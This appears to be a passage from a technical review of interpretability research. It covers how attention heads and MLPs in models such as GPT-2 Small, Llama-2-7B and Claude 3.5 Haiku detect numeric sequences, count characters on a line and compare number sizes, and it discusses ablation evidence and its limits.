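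The set-up for Llama-2-7B was also narrower. The numerals stop at 9, so only five runs of four have a single-digit answer. To save computation, the researchers searched for the circuits with bare sequences and put words between the members only when they examined attention patterns. Bare sequences contain no repeated "born in", and none of the three important heads in Llama-2-7B resembles 0.1. This would be expected if 0.1 mattered in GPT-2 Small because of the repeated words, but the comparison is inconclusive because the models differ. The researchers don't report a counterpart for 1.5 either.

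Head 5.25 behaves in much the same way on sequences with larger steps, such as "2 4 6". A head that attended only to a number's immediate predecessor would find no match there, because the list contains neither 3 nor 5. Head 5.25 therefore responds either to a wider range of gaps or to something like a steady increase.

In multi-digit numbers, the attention pattern depends on the step between numbers. When the step is a multiple of ten, the digits that change attend to each other, so the 3 of "300" attends to the 2 of "200". For other steps, the last digit of each number attends to the last digit of an earlier one. In "18 21 24", for example, the 1 of "21" attends to the 8 of "18". Comparing the two digits by size would not produce this connection, because 1 is less than 8. The head may be using the value of the whole number, which the model could have begun to assemble at the last digit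 by layer 5.

When Lan and colleagues pruned the model on sequences that go up in twos, they found heads 16.0 and 20.17 among those that remained and singled out 6.11 as especially important. They don't mention 5.25. That head shows the expected attention pattern on "2 4 6", but the ablation evidence doesn't establish whether the model needs it for such sequences. They also don't say whether 4.4 responds to larger steps in GPT-2 Small, so the clue may not apply there.

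### Tests on newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the shuffled-numerals test on a model released since Llama-2. In the closest recent work, Xu had three models, each with about a billion active parameters, continue five-item sequences of numbers, ordinals, days and months. Different kinds of head mattered in each model. In OLMoE 1B-7B, for example, disabling a group of previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 58 percentage points, while disabling the five heads that best matched the expected successor-head pattern lowered it by 2.

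Xu selected heads by whether they attend to the current token, the previous token or the continuation of an earlier copy. These criteria would not pick out a head like 4.4, which is defined by how its attention changes when the numbers are shuffled. The study gives reason not to assume that every model continues sequences in the same way, but it doesn't show whether newer models have sequence-member detection heads. To find out, a researcher would need to run ordered and shuffled lists through each model and compare every head's attention.

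## How several heads build an ordered quantity together

In "1 2 3", every token represents a number, and a head such as 4.4 in GPT-2 Small only has to relate one number to another. Other ordered quantities, such as the number of characters since the last line break, aren't in any single token, so a model has to add up the lengths of many tokens to get them. In the best-studied case, several heads in the earliest layers compute this sum together.

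### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Old emails, source code and court rulings often wrap their lines at a fixed width. To predict such text, a model has to work out when a line is full from a sequence of tokens alone. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model from Anthropic, does this. They rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the new breaks with high probability.

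In the main example, lines hold at most 50 characters and the current one has reached 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so Haiku should break the line. In a second version of the prompt, the next word is "tin", which fits. To get both right, Haiku needs the current count, the line width, and the length of a word it hasn't produced yet.

The computation starts from the lengths of single tokens, which the embeddings already encode. The average embeddings for each token length, from 1 to 14 characters, form a rough circle.

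### What the first heads contribute

Gurnee and colleagues begin with a toy design for counting with one head. Each token since the last newline gets 5% of the head's attention, and the newline gets the rest. The head writes nothing for the newline and, for every other token, a vector proportional to the token's length in characters, so the output grows with the character count. But this design only works for up to 20 tokens, which together take all of the head's attention, and it places all the counts along one straight line.

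The heads in Haiku's layer 0 use the newline in a similar way, except that each covers only part of a line. A head attends entirely to the newline for the first few tokens, then shifts its attention to a window of recent tokens. Each head makes this shift at a different distance from the newline.

The head writes a rough estimate of the character count. If it attends to the newline, the line is still short. Otherwise, the line is at least as long as the head's range, and the head writes roughly the number of tokens in that range times the average token length, between four and five characters. It also adjusts the estimate for whether the tokens in its window are long or short.

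Haiku's head 0.1 (unrelated to GPT-2 Small's head 0.1) attends to the newline for about four tokens and then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens.

| Where head 0.1 attends | Counts it favours | Counts it suppresses |
|---|---|---|
| The newline | 5 to 20 | 30 to 80 |
| Tokens shorter than 4 characters | 10 to 35 | Above 40 |
| Tokens of 5 or more characters | Above 40 | 10 to 35 |

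When the head splits its attention between the newline and other tokens, its output falls in between.

Head 0.1 alone gives only a coarse estimate of the count. The summed output of five important layer 0 heads predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. The layer 1 heads can refine the estimate because they receive the layer 0 result as well as the token lengths. MLPs affect the count about a quarter as much as attention does. Probes trained on the residual stream after layer 1 still have a typical error of about five characters.

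### Why the sum forms a curve

Each layer 0 head writes almost along a single direction, with a strength that depends on the count. If head $h$ writes along the direction $u_h$ with strength $f_h(n)$ at count $n$, the heads together write

$$c(n) = \sum_h f_h(n)\, u_h$$

An invented example with three heads shows why the path curves. Suppose the heads' directions are perpendicular and each head's strength rises from 0 to 1 over a different part of the line, the first from 0 to 40 characters, the second from 40 to 80, and the third from 80 to 120. The sum of their outputs is (0.5, 0, 0) at count 20, (1, 0.5, 0) at 60, and (1, 1, 0.5) at 100. The path turns a corner at 40 and another at 80. Real heads have overlapping ranges, which round the corners into bends. If all the strengths rose together, the sum would follow a straight line, regardless of the number of heads.

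Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's residual stream at layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages trace a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. They also found ten dictionary features that each respond to one stretch of the curve, and these stretches are wider at higher counts.

They give two reasons why a curve serves the model better than a straight line. The first is that with 150 evenly spaced points on a line, either the vectors at the far end are enormous or neighbouring counts are too close to distinguish, whereas vectors on a curve can be well separated and still have similar lengths. The second is that a straight line limits how counts can be compared. A key that contains only a number's size gives a score with no peak in the middle, and the same would be true of a count on a straight line.

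Because the curve packs 150 points into six dimensions, the similarity between two counts falls as they move apart, becomes negative, and then rises slightly again. A head that compares counts therefore gets some weak false matches, which the softmax mostly suppresses.

### Turning one curve to match another

Haiku represents the line width at the newline tokens. It seems to compute this width by counting the characters between adjacent newlines, partly using other heads. Gurnee and colleagues do not explain how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines.

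Haiku compares the count with the width using attention heads called boundary heads. The query at the current token carries the count $i$, and the key at the newline carries the width $k$. In the residual stream, the directions for count and width match best when $i = k$, but even then their cosine similarity is only about 0.25. Multiplying them by a boundary head's query and key matrices raises the peak similarity close to 1 and shifts the best match to a count slightly below the width. A random head from the same layer showed almost none of this structure.

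The head has in effect rotated one curve along the other. Reduced to a single wave of period $T$, the score is

$$s(i,k) = \cos\frac{2\pi\,(k - i - \varepsilon)}{T}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the head's offset. With $\varepsilon = 5$, the head attends most strongly to the newline at count 45 if the width is 50, and at count 75 if the width is 80. One fixed rotation therefore works for every line width.

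A head could find a number's predecessor in the same way, with a different offset. Haiku does the comparison inside attention, whereas Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct does it in MLPs.

One boundary head isn't enough to tell how many characters are left, because its output can be similar at different counts. The output of head 0, for example, is similar with 5 characters left and with 17 left. It changes most between 0 and 10 characters and between 15 and 20. The output of one of the other two heads changes most between 10 and 20, and that of the other between 5 and 15. The sum of the three outputs traces a two-dimensional curve along which the character counts are evenly spaced. Haiku has several such groups, usually of about three heads, in different layers.

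Features that respond to the approaching end of a line appear about a third of the way up the model, which is early by the midpoint definition. The model determines whether to break the line much later, about 90% of the way up. There, the characters remaining and the length of the next word lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

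### What happens when researchers change the count

To test whether Haiku uses this pattern, Gurnee and colleagues removed the main directions of the count curve at a single early layer. The model's predictions got much worse where the next token was a newline, but hardly changed elsewhere.

They then replaced the count in the "aluminum" example. If $\mu_n$ is the average vector for count $n$, the new vector is

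$$a' = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

for a chosen count $c$. They made the change at the last two tokens in three adjacent early layers, setting the earlier token six characters lower to keep the two consistent. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to alter whether Haiku broke the line. A similar substitution of the characters remaining also changed the prediction. These are strong tests because they move the model's behaviour in a predicted direction, not just a probe's reading.

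Another test changed the text itself by inserting "@@", a marker used in lists of file changes, into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line length. Some of the counting heads normally attend from one newline to the previous one, but in code they sometimes attend to "@@". The insertion drew attention away from the previous newline and disrupted the prediction of the next one. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had a moderate effect and left the newline as the top prediction. The few that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly code or delimiters, and strings that diverted more attention tended to disrupt it more.

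The interventions act on directions in the residual stream that many heads contribute to. The evidence for what each head does comes from its attention, outputs and weights. The model could probably still count roughly without one of the five layer 0 heads, but these experiments don't test that.

### Character counting in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same curve in open models, using lines of 150 characters. Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B all have it. Linear probes recovered the count best at layer 5 in the Llama and Qwen models and layer 11 in the Gemma model, with an $R^2$ between 0.79 and 0.87. None of the seven models probed had its best layer among the first two, so Haiku's very early count may not be typical.

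GPT-2 did much worse, with a best $R^2$ of 0.36. Models in the GPT-2 family predicted only 12 to 20% of the line breaks correctly, compared with 64% for Pythia-410m, which is smaller than the largest GPT-2. T-Tech suspects that differences in the training text explain the gap. GPT-2 Small's number heads therefore may not work like Haiku's counting heads.

T-Tech's evidence is only correlational, but Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, intervened on Llama-3.1-8B and measured how many characters too early it broke a line. On 150-character lines, removing the three main directions of the count curve at layer 5 of 32 raised the average error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Removing three random directions had no effect.

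The curve looks like a helix, but it makes only one turn in about 155 characters, so it lacks the short waves found in number tokens. An ideal helix also doesn't fully describe the mechanism. When Todd and colleagues removed the three dimensions of a helix fitted with probes, the error barely changed within the range of widths used for the fit. Copying a cleaner helix from a fine-tuned model into the original model reduced the original's average error across all widths only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters.

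The boundary heads have a close parallel in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) studies this model as it writes sentences of a set length, such as ten words ending in "telescope". Three heads in layer 18 of 80 (18.24, 18.28 and 18.30) read the target length, and each responds most strongly at a different distance from the end. The model shares keys among groups of heads, and these three use the same keys, so the differences in where they attend must come from their queries.

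These heads also track target lengths that aren't stated in the prompt. If a prompt contains two random strings of equal length, the model predicts that a third will be about as long. For such strings, the heads' queries and keys trace aligned curves like those in Haiku. Dunefsky and colleagues copied the activations at the closing marks of two short strings into a prompt with longer ones. The model then predicted that the third string would end at roughly the shorter length. This shows that the model represents the target length at the closing marks, but not that it needs all three heads.

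### Three scores for what a head does to a curve

Models have had plenty of wrapped text from which to learn character counting. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) tested whether the pattern extends to other ordered quantities: the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, the row and column of a table cell, and the magnitude of a number. They used Gemma-2-2B (26 layers), Gemma-2-9B (42 layers) and Qwen3-4B (36 layers).

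For each value $v$ of a quantity, they averaged the residual stream to get $\bar h_v$ and multiplied it by a head's query matrix:

$$\bar q_v = W_Q\, \bar h_v$$

They then gave each head three scores. The twist score measures how much the head changes the relative distances between values. If $d_{\text{resid}}$ lists the distances between all pairs of $\bar h_v$, and $d_Q$ lists the distances between the same pairs of $\bar q_v$, then

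$$\text{twist} = 1 - \mathrm{corr}(d_{\text{resid}},\, d_Q)$$

The alignment score measures how nearly the projected values lie along one line. It is the share of their variance that falls on the first principal component, the direction in which they vary most:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along component $j$. The ordinality score measures whether the values are still in order along that first component. With $p_v$ as the position of value $v$ on it, and $\rho$ as the Spearman rank correlation,

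$$\text{ordinality} = \left|\rho(v,\, p_v)\right|$$

To see how the scores differ, suppose four values lie almost exactly at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line in the residual stream, with slight differences in other directions that a head can amplify.

| Positions after projection | Twist | Alignment | Ordinality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 0.19 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | 1.80 | 1 | 0 |

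Despite its name, the twist score measures distortion and doesn't detect the rotation that Gurnee and colleagues found. A rigid rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so it scores zero. The score also uses only the query matrix, whereas a boundary head works by lining up queries with keys. A head with a low twist score could therefore still compare two quantities as Haiku's boundary heads do.

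### Indentation keeps its order and magnitude doesn't

To study numeric magnitude, Bassi and Tomar labelled numbers in web text by $\lfloor \log_{10} x \rfloor$, which is the number of digits minus one for a whole number. Linear probes could read this label moderately well, with a best $R^2$ on test data of 0.54 in Gemma-2-2B, 0.55 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.69 in Qwen3-4B. But the averages for the nine labels didn't form a clean one-dimensional curve in any model. It took four or five dimensions to capture 90% of their variance, and they showed no clear progression from small to large.

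The next table gives the highest twist score of any head in each model, along with the number of dimensions needed to capture 90% of the variance.

| Quantity | Dimensions | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 1 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Indentation | 2–3 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Table row | 1–4 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Numeric magnitude | 4–5 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.72 |

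In Qwen3-4B, heads distort indentation and numeric magnitude about equally strongly, but the high-twist heads for indentation keep its levels largely in order (rank correlations of at least 0.77), while those for numeric magnitude do not (at most 0.23). Bassi and Tomar conclude that the indentation heads transform an ordered quantity in a structured way, while the magnitude heads only rearrange the values.

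With six levels of indentation, a random order would reach a score of 0.77 about one time in ten, so one head with that score would be weak evidence. Several heads reached it, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The finding for magnitude is limited because the score tests order only along the main axis of each head's queries. A head could represent the order along a weaker axis, or use it through its keys.

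Bassi and Tomar also tested the directions that separate the values. They replaced a token's components along the top three directions with those of a token that had a different label, then measured how much worse a probe performed. For indentation in Gemma-2-9B, accuracy fell from 95% to 28%, while replacing the components along three random directions made almost no difference. For numeric magnitude, $R^2$ fell by more than 8 in every model, which is far worse than always predicting the average.

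These ablations measure probe accuracy, not the model's behaviour. They replace the directions along which the labels differ most, so we would expect a probe for the labels to fail without them. Bassi and Tomar acknowledge this limit. For numeric magnitude, the equivalent of Todd and colleagues' test would change the same directions and check whether the model continues a text as if the number were larger or smaller.

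### Can one token contain the quantity?

Bassi and Tomar propose that heads don't need to construct a quantity that the model can read from a single token. They put bracket depth and table columns in this group because both give simple one-dimensional curves with little twisting. Table rows and indentation require information from several positions, so heads have to build them. Numeric magnitude, in their account, requires the model to extract meaning from the text, which produces a more diffuse representation.

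The bracket result is weak support for this. An opening bracket looks the same at depth 1 and depth 5, so a model has to compute its depth from earlier brackets. Probes for depth scored at least 99% on training data but only 53 to 57% on test data. In Gemma-2-2B, the average vectors for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, while depth 0 stood apart. One dimension can capture most of the variance in such data without containing an ordered scale. A table cell's column also depends on earlier tokens, since it is the number of separators before the cell in its row.

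Numbers pose a further difficulty. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind's report, describes a tokenizer that splits numbers into digits, as Qwen's does. These models can compute how many digits a number has only by combining information across positions, much like counting characters in a line. By Bassi and Tomar's own reasoning, heads should construct this quantity.

The lack of a clean curve may therefore come partly from the measurement. If the labels include the first digits of longer numbers, no probe could do well at those tokens, because the rest of the number hasn't appeared yet. Averaging all three-digit numbers also cancels most of the short waves that encode a number's last digit. Numbers also have many roles in web text, which adds variation.

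Numerical order is clearer in more controlled texts. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* placed the numbers 4 to 20 in the same few sentences and averaged the results. The distances between the numbers' vectors followed the differences between their logarithms fairly closely, with rank correlations of up to 0.83 in Gemma-2-9B-IT and 0.79 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Adding a fixed extra distance between one-digit and two-digit numbers improved the fit at every layer in the main analysis. The same jump appeared in Llama-3-8B, which has single tokens for both 9 and 10, so splitting numbers into digits can't be the only cause.

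## From a detected sequence to the next number

At the end of a prompt like "Paul born in 5. Jane born in", GPT-2 Small has to predict "6" at the word "in". Early heads such as 4.4 connect the numbers to each other, so later components have to bring the result to the last token and add one. Lan and colleagues propose that head 7.11 carries the information there, head 9.1 picks out the latest number and promotes its successor, and MLP 9 does most of the addition.

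The table shows how far the performance score drops when they ablate each of the three.

| Component | Ablated in | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 7.11 | Pruned circuit | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| Head 7.11 | Intact model | 47% | 62% | 47% |
| Head 9.1 | Pruned circuit | 35% | 28% | 43% |
| Head 9.1 | Intact model | 9% | 30% | 44% |
| MLP 9 | Intact model | 71% | 84% | 84% |

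On numerals, an otherwise intact GPT-2 Small still performs well without head 9.1, but not without head 7.11. If the model has backups for 7.11, they are much weaker than those for 9.1.

### Bringing the numbers to the last token

At the final "in", head 7.11 attends more to recent numbers than to earlier ones. Path patching shows that it uses information from heads 1.5 and 4.4. Elsewhere in the prompt it acts partly as a previous-token head.

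Lan and colleagues are unsure what the head contributes. It may pass the sequence members to the last token in a way that reflects their order, or it may detect that a number always follows "in" in these prompts, so another is due. Their ablation gives some reason to doubt that the head only detects this pattern. A number also follows every "in" in the random lists that supply the replacement values, so ablating a head that only signalled the pattern would do little damage.

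Head 7.11 can't be the only route to the last token, though. In an example the researchers trace layer by layer, numbers are already the leading candidates at the last position after layer 5, two layers before 7.11 runs.

### The latest number and its successor

Head 9.1 attends strongly from the last token to the most recent number and hardly at all to the others. It receives information from heads 4.4 and 7.11, which may be how it finds that number.

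Head 9.1 had a successor score of 87% on the numerals from 1 to 97, using Lan and colleagues' top-five test. No other head scored as high on numerals, and the average across all heads was 3%. For number words, head 9.1 scored 91% and the average was again 3%. The input numeral was also in the top five 59% of the time, so the head partly repeats its input as well as counting up from it.

| Input | Top three outputs of head 9.1 |
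|---|---|
| 78 | 79, 80, 81 |
| six | seventh, eighth, seven |
| August | ighth, eighth, ninth |

Given a month, the head sometimes produces the next rank, such as "third" for "February", but it doesn't produce another month. It is the only head in the model that produces ranks from months, and it scores only 31% on this test.

Head 9.1 doesn't output the next month, yet removing it from the intact model reduces performance on months by 44%. Removing it reduces performance on numerals by only 9%, even though its successor score on numerals is high. A successor score is therefore a poor guide to how much a model's performance depends on a head.

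Head 9.1 may write the index of the next member, which later components then turn into a month. MLP 9 could do this because it comes immediately after the head. This explanation fits the evidence that number tokens have separate index and domain parts, but the ablations don't test it.

### Where the next number first appears

The logit lens is a way to follow a prediction as it forms. It multiplies the residual stream after each layer by the output matrix, as if the model ended there, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Lan and colleagues applied it to a prompt that gives 2, 3, 4 and 5 for four people and leaves the number for a fifth person open, so the right answer is 6. The table shows where the latest number and the answer rank at the last token:

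| After layer | Leading token | Rank of "5" | Rank of "6" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | order | Not in top three | Not in top three |
| 5 | 18 | Not in top three | Not in top three |
| 6 | 5 | First | Not in top three |
| 7 | 3 | Second | Not in top three |
| 8 | 5 | First | Second |
| 9 | 6 | Second | First |
| 10 | 6 | Not in top three | First |
| 11 | 6 | Not in top three | First |

The latest number in the sequence ranks above the correct answer after layer 8, but below it from layer 9 on. The same switch occurs in 1,531 of the 1,536 numeral prompts, 97% of the month prompts and 91% of the number-word prompts.

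Most of the exceptions among number words are prompts whose answer is "seven" or "ten". When the answer is "seven", the word already leads after layer 8. When the answer is "ten", the numeral "10" leads after layer 9, and the word overtakes it only after layer 10. In the "ten" prompts, the model seems to compute the value before selecting between the numeral and the word.

These readings are taken once per layer, after the MLP, so they can't separate the effect of MLP 9 from that of the attention heads in the same layer. The ablations suggest that the MLP matters more. Lan and colleagues conclude that MLP 9 is largely responsible for finding the next member of the sequence, and that head 9.1 may just boost the answer or act as a backup. But MLP 9 receives the output of head 9.1, so the two could also carry out successive steps of one computation.

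MLP 9 probably does not compute the next number alone. Ablating MLP 10 lowers performance by 33% to 42%, depending on the task. Haskins and Adams (2025) studied the same numeral task in *Distilled Circuits* and credit both MLPs with computing the next number.

The two papers disagree about MLP 8. Haskins and Adams found that removing it raised the logit difference by 0.146 from a baseline of about 6.1, and inferred that it pushes the model towards repeating the last number. Lan and colleagues found that ablating it lowered performance on numerals by 25%. The disagreement may come from the method, because Haskins and Adams measured MLPs by how the residual stream changes from one layer to the next, which would miss anything MLP 8 contributes through later components.

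### Why the model needs its layers to count up

GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens at the start and to score them at the end. DistilGPT-2, a six-layer model that Hugging Face trained to imitate GPT-2, does the same. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Counting in Distil-GPT2* (Teplica, 2023) explains why sharing the matrix prevents a model from counting up with its embeddings alone.

Suppose the model had no attention heads or MLPs, and ignore position. If $e_s$ is the embedding of the current token, the score for each candidate $t$ would be

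$$e_t \cdot e_s = \lVert e_t \rVert\, \lVert e_s \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two embeddings. If all embeddings are about equally long, the score is highest when $\theta = 0$, which means that the model repeats the current token. A "3" gives "3". To get "4", attention heads or MLPs have to change the vector.

A model with separate matrices wouldn't have this problem. Training could make the output vector for "4" equal to the embedding of "3", and so on for every number, and the model would count up without any layers in between.

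A shared matrix can also produce the next number if the embeddings get longer along the sequence. For example, three two-dimensional vectors could lie at 0°, 30° and 60°, with lengths 1, 1.2 and 1.44. The first has a dot product of 1 with itself, 1.04 with the second and 0.72 with the third, so the output is the second. The second has a dot product of 1.04 with the first, 1.44 with itself and 1.50 with the third, so the output is the third. Teplica considers this effect too delicate to matter in real models.

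The shared matrix probably also explains the pattern in the logit lens. When a head copies the "5" to the last token, the logit lens decodes the copy as "5" until another component changes it to "6".

To find the components that do the counting in DistilGPT-2, Teplica gave it lists of 30 consecutive numbers, such as "147 148 149", with no words in between. The model predicted the next number with about 99.8% accuracy. Teplica then replaced the outputs of attention heads with their outputs on a different list of consecutive numbers. With all the MLPs and six of the 72 heads left intact, accuracy was still 86%.

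The MLPs appear to do much of the digit processing. About a third of the most important 0.5% of neurons respond mainly to a number's last digit, and the activations of another third vary slowly with the number's size. Ablating a single layer 4 neuron with a period of 5 lowered the probability of the right answer by several percentage points.

Haskins and Adams found counterparts in DistilGPT-2 for three of the heads in GPT-2 Small. They matched the heads by what each one attends to, and measured how much performance drops without it.

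| GPT-2 Small | Drop | DistilGPT-2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 4.4 | 33% | Head 2.4 | 88% |
| Head 7.11 | 42% | Head 3.11 | 73% |
| Head 9.1 | 35% | Head 4.1 | 78% |

DistilGPT-2 depends much more on each head than GPT-2 Small does, and its MLP 4 seems to combine the functions of GPT-2 Small's MLPs 9 and 10. Corresponding heads in the two models have the same number within their layers, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Developers often start a distilled model from copies of some of the original's layers, so DistilGPT-2 probably inherited these heads. Their similarity is therefore weak evidence that separately trained models arrive at the same circuit.

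Of the three DistilGPT-2 heads in the table, only 4.1 is among the six that Teplica found sufficient. The absence of 3.11 makes sense because in a list without words, the last token is already the latest number, so less information has to move there from earlier tokens.

### Successor heads in other models

Gould and colleagues found successor heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models. They calculate their successor score from the "effective OV circuit", which includes the model's first MLP.

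Including the first MLP matters because later heads rarely receive a raw embedding. In GPT-2 Small, ablating MLP 0 lowers performance by 63% to 96%, and Lan and colleagues suggest that the layer acts as a further embedding step.

Larger models can have many heads that count up. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) searched the weights of several models for heads that turn a year into the following one, such as 1728 into 1729. They counted a head if the right year was among its top ten outputs for at least 15% of the years tested. By this rather lenient standard, GPT-2 XL has 47 such heads out of 1,200 and Pythia-12B has 22. The best head in Pythia-12B had the right year in its top ten for every year tested.

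Removing the highest-scoring of these heads cut Pythia-12B's accuracy on the following-year task from 92% to zero, whereas removing the same number of random heads left it at 87%. Removing the highest-scoring heads lowered accuracy on other tasks only from 83% to 79%, so these heads are fairly specific. However, the random heads could come from any layer, so they are a weaker control than heads matched by layer.

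In Llama-2-7B, Lan and colleagues identify head 20.17 as the successor head. Like 9.1, it attends from the last token to the latest member of the sequence. Its successor score is 33%, much lower than 9.1's but far above the model's average of 0.5%. Ablating it in the pruned circuits lowers performance by 57% for numerals, 40% for number words and 27% for months.

The role of head 16.0 is unclear, though ablating it lowers performance by 27%, 14% and 14% on the same tasks. Its attention pattern slightly resembles that of 7.11, but in the researchers' example, tokens mostly attend to the full stop after the first clause, which doesn't suggest an obvious function.

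Lan and colleagues also ablated heads 5.25, 16.0 and 20.17 together in Llama-2-7B and tested it on word problems. For questions like "If this month is August, and 9 months pass, what month is it?", the model failed 37% of those it had answered correctly before the ablation, compared with 13% when three random heads were ablated. For questions about dates, the figures were 24% and 9%, and the wrong answers were often off by only a few days.

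On the month questions, the model still answered correctly as long as any one of the three heads remained. If the heads formed a chain in which one detects the sequence, another carries the result and the last counts up, removing any of them should make the model fail. On these questions they behave more like substitutes for one another. The questions also contain no ordered list, so the heads must be contributing something other than a signal that a list is in order.

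A successor head is easier to recognise by its output than by its attention pattern. When Xu screened three models for heads that attend to the current item, the top candidate in Pythia 1B gave 91% of its attention to the previous token instead.

### Larger numbers, acronyms and copying

Successor heads have a bias towards larger numbers. Given 25, they favour 26, but they also tend to score other numbers above 25 higher than numbers below it. The outputs of head 9.1 for "78" fit this pattern, with 80 and 81 ranked directly below 79.

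The mod-10 features that Gould and colleagues found don't explain the bias. They encode only the last digit, so a head that used nothing else would score 16, 26 and 36 equally after 25. A head with the bias must also use some information about the size of the whole number, though this need not be precise.

The bias would explain why the researchers could edit a number's last digit upwards but not downwards. Replacing the feature for 5 in "25" with the feature for 7 should produce 28, which the bias also makes more likely. Replacing it with the feature for 2 should produce 23, but the rest of the vector still represents a number in the middle twenties, and the bias makes any smaller number less likely.

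Successor heads also do things unrelated to counting. Gould and colleagues found that, in ordinary text, the successor head of Pythia-1.4B also helps predict acronyms, copy earlier tokens and predict numbers greater than an earlier one. In numbered lists, it contributed to the right continuation in all 64 prompts they tried. But ablating such a head removes its other functions too, so a drop in performance on varied text can't be attributed only to the loss of counting.

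### Counting up without checking the list

A successor score comes from one token at a time. The calculation for "3" doesn't include "1" or "2", so a head can score perfectly without any information about whether a list is in order. If it attends to the "3" in "8 1 3", it will promote "4" as it would in "1 2 3". But in most text, "4" doesn't follow "3", so something else has to determine when to count up. The early heads are good candidates because their attention depends on the other numbers in the list.

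The clearest evidence for this division comes from an accident in Teplica's study of DistilGPT-2. The first version of the experiment replaced each head's output with its output on a random list of numbers, and head 2.4 appeared very important. When the replacements came from another list of consecutive numbers, replacing head 2.4's output had almost no effect.

Replacing "147 148 149" with "325 326 327" changes the values but not the order, whereas a random list changes both. Head 2.4 therefore seems to carry information about the list's order and very little about which numbers are in it. Head 4.1, the successor head, still mattered when the replacement list was consecutive, as expected if it carries the value of the latest number.

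Head 2.4 attends from each number to the number that is one lower. It also attends, somewhat less strongly, to numbers that are 11, 21 or 31 lower, so at "25" it attends most to 24, then to 14 and 4. This pattern persists when the list is shuffled or other text separates the numbers, so the head matches values, not positions. To find the source of this pattern, Teplica ablated neurons in the first two MLPs and measured the effect on the head's attention to the number that is 11 lower. Many of the neurons whose ablation changed this attention respond to the last digit.

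This is the best available clue to the kind of order 4.4 detects, because 2.4 is its counterpart. If 4.4 works the same way, it attends to each number's predecessor wherever that appears. The averaged attention maps would hardly show this for shuffled lists. Lan and colleagues' prompts could hardly have revealed the weaker matches, because 1 and 12 are the only numbers in the prompts' range that are 11 apart.

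It remains unclear how this signal affects the successor head. It could change where head 9.1 attends, or change how MLP 9 processes 9.1's output without affecting 9.1 itself. The connections from 4.4 to 9.1, both direct and through 7.11, make the first plausible. Comparing "1 2 3" with "2 1 3" in the same template could test this. The last number is 3 in both, so if 9.1 attends to it less in the shuffled list, order affects where 9.1 attends. If 9.1's attention and output stay the same and only the final prediction changes, some other component must determine whether the model counts up.

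## How models compare the size of numbers

To complete some texts correctly, a model has to compare numbers. For example, a war that began in 1732 can't have ended in 1725. Continuing "1 2 3" is different, because the model needs the number after 3 but doesn't have to determine that 4 is larger than 3. Researchers have closely traced how GPT-2 Small and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compare numbers. In both models, attention heads carry a number to another position, and MLPs do most of the comparing.

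### Predicting when a war ended

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two-digit ending above 32 makes sense. They varied the noun, the century and the start year, and left out years that GPT-2's tokenizer encodes as a single token. The remaining years split into two tokens, such as "17" and "32", so the model can complete the date with one token.

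If $y$ is the last two digits of the start year and $p_z$ is the probability of the ending $z$, they scored the model by

$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{z>y} p_z - \sum_{z\le y} p_z$$

The probability of valid endings minus that of invalid ones averaged 81.7% over 10,000 prompts. If nearly all the probability goes to two-digit endings, valid ones get about 91%. The probability of an ending falls off again 15 to 20 years after the war's start, probably because few wars in the training text last longer.

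To find the components responsible, the researchers used path patching with corrupted prompts in which the start year ends in 01, which changes the number but not its format. A component that receives "1701" instead of "1732" favours any year after 1701, including many that are too early for the original prompt.

The circuit consists of MLPs 8 to 11 and several heads in layers 5 to 9. The researchers name seven heads in their text, while Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) count eight in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. When everything outside the circuit received the corrupted prompts, the probability difference was 72.7%, which is 89.5% of its original value. When only the circuit received them, the difference fell to −36.6%, meaning the model gave invalid years more probability than valid ones.

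### Heads carry the year and MLPs compare it

At the final "17", the heads in the circuit attend to the "32", and their output raises the score of "32" more than that of any other token. The heads seem to pass on the start year without computing which years come later.

The pattern changes at MLPs 9 and 10, which raise the scores of years after the start year. MLP 11 raises the scores of roughly the first 50 years after it. MLP 8 shows no such pattern and affects the output mostly through later MLPs. The table shows how far performance drops when the researchers corrupt each MLP's direct path to the output or its paths through later MLPs.

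| Component | Direct path | Through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |

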